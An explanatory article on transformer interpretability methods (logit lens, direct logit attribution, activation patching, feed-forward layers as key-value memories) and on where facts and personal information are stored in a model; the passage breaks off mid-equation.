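# Layer attribution and the logit lens: locating facts, tasks and personal memory in transformer layers

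## What does it mean to say where information is in a transformer?

Layer attribution and the logit lens are methods for studying the inside of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Layer attribution divides a model's prediction among the layers that contributed to it. The logit lens turns the state of a middle layer into a ranking of words, as if the model had stopped there. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

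Researchers have used these methods to look for where a model holds a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The same methods might show where a model holds a fact about one private person. The answer depends on what "where" means, because saying that information is in layer 12 could mean at least five different things. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how a transformer works.

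### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text and predicts how it continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models common in this research, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

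An embedding matrix then supplies a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position and that every layer adds its output to. The term and this description come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which gives the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

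Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the work of layer l at one token position as:

x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here x_(l−1) is the residual stream as it arrives from the layer below, a_l is the vector that the attention heads add, m_l is the vector that the feed-forward layer adds, and x_l is the total that goes on to the next layer. All four vectors have the same length. Writing the equation out for all L layers shows that the final state is a running sum that begins with the embedding x_0:

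x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a weight for the current position and for each position before it, and the weights add up to one. It multiplies the residual stream at each of those positions by a matrix and averages the results according to the weights. It then multiplies the average by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A layer runs many heads in parallel, and a_l is the sum of their outputs. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts the next word at the position of "in". The embedding of "in" contains nothing about towers, so attention heads must bring that information from the position of "Tower".

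The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, one for each of its neurons, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. In most models the feed-forward layer's input already includes a_l, but in GPT-J the attention and feed-forward layers both take x_(l−1) as input and run in parallel.

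The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of a layer processes it and once more before the output. Barez and colleagues explain that, for any single input, most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, leaving only multiplication by one number. Many papers therefore drop it from the algebra. But this number depends on the whole vector, so anyone dividing a prediction among layers has to decide how to treat it.

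At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "France" and "Rome", with logits of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again. Lincroft and colleagues stress that each run can draw only on the model's trained weights and the text in the prompt.

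Transformers are unusually easy to break into parts because each layer adds a separate term to the running sum. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads remove information by adding its negative. But each term depends on the earlier ones. Layer 20 computes its addition from everything that layers 1 to 19 put into the stream, so a contribution labelled "layer 20" may be little more than a response to something layer 5 added.

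Some newer models do not fit the simple equation. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with hyper-connections, which have several parallel residual streams, usually no more than four. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of the streams as its input and distributes its output among them, using learned weights for both steps. DeepSeek uses a version of this design in a released model family, described in its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of what the separate streams do, reports that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not naturally extend to several. For closed models, it is hard to know which design is used. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The findings of Geva and colleagues come from GPT-2 and GPT-J,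 which both have one stream.

### Five meanings of "in layer 12"

Suppose a researcher reports that the location of the Eiffel Tower is in layer 12 of some model. This could mean that:

- Layer 12 stores the information. Its weights, which training fixed and which stay the same for every prompt, contain the link between the tower and Paris.
- The information is passing through. The prompt supplied it, and the residual stream still carries it at layer 12.
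- The information is decodable at layer 12. Some reading method can recover it from an activation there, an activation being any vector that the model computes during a run.
- The model uses the information at layer 12. The output would be different if that activation lacked it.
- An edit at layer 12 changes the information. After someone alters the layer, the model gives a different location.

Papers often infer one of these from another, most often that information is used because it is decodable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, where a chat model declines a request. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer could encode something else that affects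 both the activations and the refusal. Barez and colleagues add that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change its computation during a run. Ablation means removing a component, or one direction in the residual stream, and measuring the change in the output. The crudest way to remove a component is to overwrite its output with zeros. Geva and colleagues did this to a_l or m_l at the last token of a subject's name, for ten consecutive layers at a time. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average output over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a model.

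If ablating a component ruins the output, that component was necessary for the output on the prompts tested, but an unchanged output is much weaker evidence that the component was unnecessary, because another component may have compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the work. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was. Overwriting an activation with zeros also destroys all the information it carries. For example, an activation in the middle of "The Colosseum is in" may carry the facts that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location.

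Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt such as "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and overwrites one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the model carries that information. What the map shows depends on the source prompt. If the source is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same but the language changes, so the map shows where the model represents the language.

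Patching uses a clean prompt that produces the right answer and a corrupted one that does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer.

The two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. The circuit needs the head, but restoring the head's output alone does not bring the answer back. Restoring the neuron's output does, because that output already contains the results of the earlier steps. So a patch that restores an answer may be at a point the information passes through after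 entering elsewhere. When two components are redundant, corrupting either one leaves the answer intact, and only the restoring test reveals them.

For these reasons the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated activations. Even a good set of interventions does not prove that the information is in only one place. Joshi and colleagues would allow only the claim that intervening at a certain place changes the behaviour under the tested conditions.

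### One sentence, five answers

The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" shows how much the five meanings can differ. The word "Paris" is not in the prompt, and the model has only the prompt and its weights to draw on, so the weights must store the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris. This argument is solid, but it does not show which layers store the link.

The prompt supplies the name "Eiffel Tower", and that name passes through the layers. A different prompt could also supply the location. If it began with "In this novel the Eiffel Tower stands in Madrid", a model might well answer "Madrid", and a researcher might find "Madrid" at layer 12 even though no weight in the model links the tower to that city.

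Lincroft and colleagues tested both decoding and use in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave it the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and applied the logit lens to layer 20 at the position of "Tower". "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so the location was decodable there. They then copied that activation into layer 20 at the last token of "Colosseum" in a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The activation was therefore sufficient to change the answer, at least for this pair of prompts.

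The patch does not show that layer 20 stores the fact, because it replaced the whole residual stream at that position, including everything that layers 1 to 19 had added. The weights responsible could be in any of those layers or in several. Later layers could also contribute, for instance by turning a representation of the tower into the name of its city. Once attention heads have copied the relevant information to the end of the prompt, "Paris" could remain decodable at "Tower" in later layers, even though changing it there would no longer affect the answer.

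Editing a layer can give yet another answer about where a fact is stored. An engineer could retrain layer 60 to add a large vector in favour of "Rome" whenever the residual stream represents the Eiffel Tower. The model would then give the wrong city, even though layer 60 never stored the right one and the original link is still in earlier layers' weights. Conversely, altering a layer that does store the fact may not change the answer if there is a redundant copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that finding and causally confirming a mechanism does not mean one can reliably control the behaviour.

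### Facts about one person

Personal memory means facts about a particular person that a model or an assistant can recall and use. Suppose a woman tells an assistant in March that Dr Okafor is her cardiologist. In June she asks it to draft a letter to "my cardiologist", and the draft begins "Dear Dr Okafor". The name must have come from the weights or the prompt, since a run of the model has no other source. Developers can, for example, put it in the weights by training the model further on her conversations, or in the prompt by having software insert a saved note.

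This difference matters a great deal for her privacy, because a cardiologist's name suggests a heart condition. If the name is in weights that serve many users, a stranger's question might elicit it, whereas a note added only to her own prompts cannot reach a stranger's run unless the surrounding software fails. An auditor may also reasonably worry about a name that can be recovered from an activation, even if it never affects a reply. Barez and colleagues count auditing for encoded sensitive information among the proper uses of probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations.

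If she asks the company to delete the name, the company has to remove it from wherever it is stored. Erasing a note keeps the name out of future prompts, provided no other copy exists. Erasing it from the weights means changing numbers that also serve other purposes, and the name may still be stored there after the assistant stops giving it. Correction is a separate problem, because when she moves to a new cardiologist, the assistant has to use the new name in letters, reminders and answers to indirect questions. An edit that fixes the reply to "Who is my cardiologist?" could still leave "Dear Dr Okafor" at the top of the next letter.

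## How does the logit lens read a layer, and how is a prediction divided among layers?

The logit lens puts a middle layer's residual stream through the output step that normally receives only the final layer's. This is possible because the stream has the same length at every layer. The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. A commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, had used essentially the same technique a few months before.

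A related method, direct logit attribution, divides a token's final score into the amounts each layer added. It is easy to confuse with the logit lens because both multiply a vector from inside the model by the unembedding matrix.

### Decoding a middle layer

To read layer l at some token position, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, saves the residual stream x_l at that position, and computes

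p_l = softmax(W_U norm(x_l))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, and p_l gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised stream, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The more closely the stream aligns with a token's row, the higher the token's logit. The lens needs no training because the model already contains everything in the formula.

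At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, uses this as a check on every prompt. At a middle layer, the formula gives the scores the model would produce if the later layers added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls these scores "pseudo-logits".

Reading every layer in turn gives a trajectory of the model's predictions. In *Week 1*, a set of course notes from Northeastern University, the top token for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". *Semantic Gravity Wells* uses trajectories to show roughly where an instruction not to use a word takes effect. In its 28-layer model, numbered from layer 0, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 whether or not the model went on to use the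 word. After that, the probability kept rising when the model used the word, but peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model avoided it.

The vocabulary limits what the lens can show. A name that takes several tokens has no row of its own, so the same study scores it by its first token. A token with several meanings has only one row. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-2B on the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The lens scored "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect", but the software fault and the animal share the row for "bug", so the score alone cannot separate the two senses. The paper trained a small network to break the rows into features that many tokens share. The features that contributed most to the gap concerned software defects.

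### The 2020 experiment on GPT-2

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The plots were grids with one column per token and one row per layer. In one of them, each cell showed the top-ranked token. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readings passed through "oreceptor" before reaching "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175" they showed "million" and then settled on a comma, although the abstract has "billion". So the readings converge on the model's answer, which may be wrong.

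Another grid gave the rank, at each layer, of the token that the model finally put first. In most cases the middle layers had already narrowed the candidates down a great deal, even if their order was still wrong. A further grid compared whole distributions, using the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities p_L and the layer's probabilities p_l:

KL = Σ_t p_L(t) log(p_L(t) / p_l(t))

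The sum runs over every token t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the layer gives a low probability to tokens that are likely in the final output. After the first layer, the readings moved fairly smoothly towards the final output.

The plots generally showed nonsense in some very early layers, then shallow guesses with the right part of speech or style, then better guesses, though some of these stages were sometimes missing. The idea that networks with residual connections refine a guess step by step is older than the lens, as *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes, but the plots showed this happening in a language model.

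The input token seemed to disappear after a single layer, when the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. This depended partly on the measure. KL divergence is not a distance, and the jump was much smaller when nostalgebraist followed commenters' advice and compared each layer with the input instead. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

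One test used a text containing the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked poorly at that position until the last few layers. Since the model copied the word, it must have kept it in a form the lens did not reveal there. At the first "plasma", the word remained unusually visible in later layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but had trouble explaining why the tokens "G" and "PT" were not similarly preserved in the GPT-3 abstract. Barez and colleagues report that predictions can also converge late in other tasks where the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

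The lens could fail on a model with exactly the same outputs as GPT-2. If each layer rotated the stream in some arbitrary way and later layers compensated, the outputs would be unchanged but the lens would produce gibberish. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2's layers don't do this. First, they have residual connections, so they only add to the stream, and a given direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, penalizes one large change more than several small ones. A change of size 1 in a single layer adds a penalty of 1, while changes of 0.1 in each of ten layers add 0.01 each, or 0.1 in total. Training therefore encourages the model to move from input to output gradually.

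This explanation is plausible, but the post includes no test of it, such as training models without weight decay. It also fits poorly with the abrupt change at the first layer, which nostalgebraist had not expected. One commenter suggested that this change occurs because the embedding reflects a single word, while the first layer can already use hundreds of words of context.

The post presents the lens as one way of extracting information from activations and says they probably contain other information that token scores cannot show. A reading can also be suggestive but inconclusive. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, one student gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This looks like a trace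 of a gender stereotype, but the student was unsure how to draw general conclusions from it, and one prompt could hardly support any. The lens also works much less well on some other models than on GPT-2, so researchers later developed corrected versions.

### Dividing the final score

A lens reading at layer 12 reflects everything that layers 1 to 12 have added. To find out what layer 12 itself contributed, a researcher can go back to the running sum that makes up the final stream. Leave out normalisation for the moment, and write w_t for token t's row of the unembedding matrix. The token's final logit is w_t · x_L. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so

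logit_t = w_t · x_0 + w_t · (a_1 + m_1) + … + w_t · (a_L + m_L)

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses direct logit attribution, which splits a token's final logit into one term per layer. Each term is the amount that the layer added directly to the logit. Terms can be negative, and they add up exactly to the final logit.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides a layer's term further, among its attention heads and feed-forward neurons, and divides each head's share among the token positions from which the head took information. A researcher can also multiply one component's output by the whole unembedding matrix to see which tokens' scores it raises or lowers. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) give an example from the small model OPT-125m. The model reads about a war that began in 1732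 and has to predict the last two digits of the year it ended. The feed-forward part of layer 10 raises the scores of numbers above 32.

Researchers often divide the gap between two tokens' logits among layers, rather than a single token's logit. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a layer could add a lot to the logit for "Paris" without making "Paris" any more likely. The gap avoids this problem because it depends only on the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the words "A report about the Impressionists". The probability of "has" was 2.2 per cent and that of "have" 0.1 per cent, a gap of 3.1 logits. They traced the gap mainly to "report", the grammatical subject, even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer to the verb.

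Tracing a gap back to words takes an extra step, because attention mixes information from several words into each position. Suppose two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and one earlier word accounts for half of the information at the first position and a quarter at the second. Ferrando and colleagues would credit that word with 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

### Paris and Rome

A very small invented model shows how the lens and the attribution differ. Its stream has two numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens, with these rows in the unembedding matrix: (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the". Suppose that the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", that the stream at the last position starts at (0.5, 0.5), and that three layers then add to it. Without normalisation, the results are:

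| | Vector added | Stream afterwards | Logits of Paris, Rome, the | Lens probability of Paris | Contribution to Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1, 3, 2 | 0.09 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, 1) | 4, 2, 3 | 0.67 | +4 |
| Layer 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) | 5, 1, 3 | 0.87 | +2 |

Layer 2, for example, adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the logit of Paris and 2 × (−0.5) = −1 to that of Rome, so it widens the gap by 4. The layers' contributions to the gap add up to 4, which equals the final gap of 5 − 1.

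The lens ranks Rome first after layer 1 and Paris first after layers 2 and 3. Its reading is strongest after layer 3, mostly because of what was already in the stream, since layer 3 contributed only half as much to the gap as layer 2. In the terms of *IG-Lens* (2026), a paper on dividing probabilities among layers, the lens reads a level and does not allocate a change, meaning that it shows the prediction after each layer but not how much each layer contributed to it.

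The division among layers also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. Layer 2 contributed twice as much as layer 3 to the logit gap, but it raised the probability of Paris nearly three times as much, by 0.58 compared with 0.20. The ratios differ because the probability also depends on the logit of "the" and has less room to rise as it approaches 1.

### The problem of normalisation

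Normalisation makes it harder to divide the prediction among layers. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared numbers. For the final stream (2.5, 0.5) the divisor is about 1.80, which reduces the gap between Paris and Rome from 4 to 2.22. That divisor depends on the contributions of all three layers.

The usual solution is to record the divisor during the run and treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that this leaves the model's output unchanged while making the normalisation linear, so that the contributions add up again. But some papers do something else. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the lens at every layer and treats the change from one reading to the next as a layer's contribution,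 with each reading using its own divisor. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives a formula that normalises each layer's addition separately. In the Paris and Rome example, the three methods give these contributions to the gap:

| | Final divisor for every layer | Change between lens readings | Each addition normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
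| Layer 1 | −1.11 | −1.79 | −2.83 |
| Layer 2 | +2.22 | +3.05 | +3.58 |
| Layer 3 | +1.11 | +0.95 | +4.00 |
| Total | 2.22 | 2.22 | 4.75 |

Normalising each layer's addition separately makes layer 3 look the most important, because it scales a small addition to the same size as a large one. The layers' contributions also no longer add up to the model's output. Van Duijn and colleagues may mean the formula as shorthand for a shared divisor, but anyone who applies it literally will get misleading results.

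Even the usual solution, a fixed divisor, can be inaccurate. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared it with what they call the direct effect, which they measure by subtracting a component's output from the final stream, normalising what is left and seeing how much the logits change. In the example, subtracting layer 3's addition reduces the gap by 0.95, whereas using the fixed divisor gives 1.11. They compared the two for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. The average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent. They then trained the model to work with constants in place of the divisors, which made its predictions only slightly worse, and the error fell to zero.

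An error of 49 per cent is a good reason not to read much into small differences between heads. The comparison covered only single logits and single heads, so the error may be different for logit gaps or whole layers. *IG-Lens* avoids the fixed divisor by following the prediction through the normalisation as the stream moves from one layer's state to the next. The resulting shares of probability add up exactly, but each share measures only what the output step can read beyond what it could read at the previous layer the researcher chose.

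### Effects that pass through later layers

Direct logit attribution measures only the effect that a layer's output has on the logits directly through the unembedding matrix. It leaves out any effect the output has by changing what later layers compute.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, tests GPT-2 Small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". Over eight prompts, the correct name (Mary in this example) led the other by 3.55 logits on average, which makes it about 35 times as likely. Under the logit lens, the model could not do the task at all until layer 7. Almost all of the gap between the names came from the attention heads in layer 9, and heads in layers 10 and 11 then reduced it.

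By this measure, layer 9 accounts for nearly all of the gap, but it relies on information moved by earlier layers. The tutorial then tests the same model with activation patching, using pairs of prompts that differ in which name appears twice. In the early layers, the activation that mattered was at the second mention of the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moved to the last token, where layer 9 could use it. This move barely changed the gap directly, so the attribution gives layers 7 and 8 hardly any credit.

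If a component works mainly through later ones, even the list of tokens it appears to promote can be misleading. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls such readings "illusory" because they describe a side effect of the component. If a later attention head reads the component's output, the researcher should multiply that output by the head's matrices before applying the unembedding matrix. Other components affect where a later head attends, and their outputs may not resemble any answer.

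The method can still find components that matter. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) studied questions about a long text in which the model must infer the answer from one relevant passage rather than copy it. They scored each head by how much it added directly to the answer's logit from that passage, minus what it added from an equal length of other text. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap score between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which is based on where heads attend, reduced the score only to 0.292.

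But their results also show that a large direct contribution is not enough to establish that a head matters. Some heads added a lot to the correct answer's logit from irrelevant parts of the text, and ablating them barely changed the score. Only two of the top ten heads found by activation patching in Qwen3-8B, and three of the top ten in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by direct contribution. Gema and colleagues therefore claim only that the heads they found are important together, not that each one is important by itself.

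### Which layer "knows" the answer?

Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that if "Paris" goes from 100th to first place in the lens reading at layer 14, that layer's attention heads or feed-forward part retrieved the fact. By this rule, layer 2 would have retrieved the fact in the Paris and Rome example. It also makes the largest contribution to the gap.

The rule fails in the John and Mary example because the jump occurs at layer 9, whose heads copy a name from the prompt. They would do the same for Tom and James, so layer 9 need not store anything about Mary. A jump for "Paris" could likewise come from a head that copies the city from an earlier position, after another layer has retrieved it.

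Sometimes the lens reads a better answer from a middle layer than the model gives as its final output. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes an experiment that put misleading examples in the prompt. The lens's accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens to find where models lose the right answer when counting characters. In these cases the lens could decode the right answer at a middle layer, but we would need evidence that later layers could use that answer before saying that the model knew it.

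Very different mechanisms can produce the same readings and contributions, even when the final answer is right. Suppose layers 2 and 3 of the small model add their vectors only if the second number in the stream is at least 1. Because of layer 1, that number is 1.5 when layer 2 receives the stream and 1 when layer 3 does. If a researcher ablates layer 1, the stream stays at (0.5, 0.5), the later layers add nothing, and the three tokens tie. Layer 1's direct contribution lowers the gap by 2, but removing the layer also lowers the gap, from 4 to 0. Perhaps layer 1 recognises the tower and the later layers supply the city.

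Suppose instead that layers 2 and 3 always add the same vectors, whatever is in the stream. Ablating layer 1 would then widen the gap from 4 to 6, so layer 1's only effect would be to narrow it. Both versions of the model produce the same lens readings and direct contributions. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ablate layer 1 or examine the weights of layers 2 and 3.

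## What do feed-forward layers store, according to Geva and colleagues?

Direct logit attribution can divide a feed-forward layer's contribution among its neurons, but it gives only a number for each one. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted each neuron as a small memory with two parts: a key, which detects a pattern in the text so far, and a value, which makes certain next words more likely. Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so on this account most of its weights store such pairs.

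### Keys and values

A feed-forward layer passes its input x through two matrices, with a simple function f in between. Call the rows of the first matrix k_1, k_2 and so on, with one row per neuron, and the rows of the second matrix v_1, v_2 and so on. The first step takes the dot product of x with every k_i, and the last step adds up the v_i, each scaled by its neuron's activation. Leaving out constant terms,

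FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

Here k_i is neuron i's key and v_i is its value vector. Suppose x is (1, 2) and three neurons have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products of x with these keys are 1, 2 and −1. If f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the activations are 1, 2 and 0. With the value vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 5), the layer's output is 1 × (2, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (2, 2), and the third neuron adds nothing.

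An older type of network component, the key-value memory, has almost the same formula as a feed-forward layer. It compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a weighted average of their values. It differs only in using softmax in place of the feed-forward layer's activation function, f, so its weights add up to one.

But the formula holds for any feed-forward layer, including an untrained one with random weights. Whether the neurons act as memories depends on which inputs activate the keys and how the values affect the output, and only experiments can show that.

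### The patterns that activate keys

Geva and colleagues studied an existing 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, each with one key, for a total of 65,536 keys. They picked ten keys per layer at random and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. For example, the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each key, a graduate student then read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and listed every pattern found in at least three of them. The student labelled each pattern as shallow (a repeated phrase, for example) or semantic (a shared topic).

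The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and an average of 3.6 per key. One key in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", whatever the subject. A key in layer 6 responded to "base" or "bases" in military texts, and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows, though the texts had no particular word in common. Shallow patterns were more common in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. In a further test on 1,600 keys, removing the last word of a prefix affected the activation more than removing the first, but the last word mattered less in the upper layers.

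Three prefixes out of 25 is a lenient standard for identifying a pattern. Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern would be unlikely to recur that often by chance, but they did not report how many patterns the students saw in random sets of prefixes. Between 20 and 35 per cent of the prefixes fitted no pattern.

The students also saw only the most extreme activations, 25 prefixes out of more than 100 million. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that looking only at the strongest activations makes neurons seem easier to interpret than they are. On an interpretability test that used only those activations, individual neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as features from a network designed to be more interpretable. The neurons did noticeably worse when the test sampled the whole range, because a single neuron often responds more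 weakly to several unrelated things.

*MemoryLLM* (2026), which proposes a transformer whose feed-forward layers do not depend on the residual stream, raises a different objection. A key in a middle layer receives the residual stream rather than the words themselves. Earlier layers have already added information from the context to that stream, so there is no simple way to trace it back to words in the input. The television key in layer 16, for instance, may only be responding to a topic that lower layers had already identified, so the experiment shows which texts activate the key but not that the key itself recognises them.

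### The words that values favour

To interpret a value vector, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with the residual stream, and ranked the vocabulary by the resulting scores. A positive activation scales all the scores equally, so a neuron has the same ranking for every prompt. The method assumes that every layer represents tokens the same way the final layer does, which they called a naive assumption.

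If a neuron is a memory, its value should favour the word that tends to follow the key's pattern. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the value's top-ranked word with the word that came next after the key's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent. Picking a word at random from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 would produce a match 0.0004 per cent of the time.

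Random guessing is a very weak baseline because some words are far more common than others. Always guessing "the" would be right about 5 per cent of the time in ordinary English. The rise from lower to upper layers is more informative, as is the fact that the correct next word also moved up the values' rankings.

They then looked at the 100 values that gave the highest probability to their top word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the top word matched the actual next word for at least one of the corresponding key's 50 strongest prefixes. One value in layer 16 had "line" as its top word, which came next after 42 of the 50 prefixes, including one that ended "one ship of the". Another had "jail", which came next after only two. The other 54 values had no matches, even though they too had been selected for the high probability they gave their top word.

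Some neurons in the upper layers fit the key-value description well. They store a phrase and its usual ending, such as "ship of the" → "line". The lower layers have keys with recognisable patterns, but their values do not predict the next word. These layers may represent tokens differently from the last layer, in which case multiplying their values by the unembedding matrix would give misleading scores.

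### Hundreds of memories at once

A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. Geva and colleagues took 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training set and compared the top word of each layer's total output with the top word of each neuron's value. In every layer, the output's top word matched no neuron's top word for at least about 68 per cent of the prefixes. When a neuron did match, the word was usually a very common one such as "the" or "of", and the prefix was often shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggested that single neurons may hold only very common patterns.

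The layers combined in a similar way. About a third of the model's final predictions already ranked first in the residual stream in the bottom few layers, and in most cases a feed-forward layer left the leading word in place even though its own top word was different. When the leading word did change, it rarely became the feed-forward layer's top word and usually became one that neither the layer nor the residual stream had ranked first. The feed-forward layer may therefore work partly by lowering the leading candidate's probability so that another word overtakes it.

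These results show that "memory" is a looser term here than it first appears. A table lookup returns one entry, but a feed-forward layer returns a mixture of hundreds, and the mixture's top word is usually not the top word of any single entry. Someone looking for a stored piece of information by reading one value at a time could easily miss it.

### Promoting concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped the idea that a value predicts one particular next word and asked whether its top tokens have something in common. They also worked out what a neuron does to the probabilities. Write m for the neuron's activation, v for its value vector and w_t for token t's row of the unembedding matrix. Adding m v to the residual stream x gives

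p(t) ∝ exp(w_t · x) × exp(m w_t · v)

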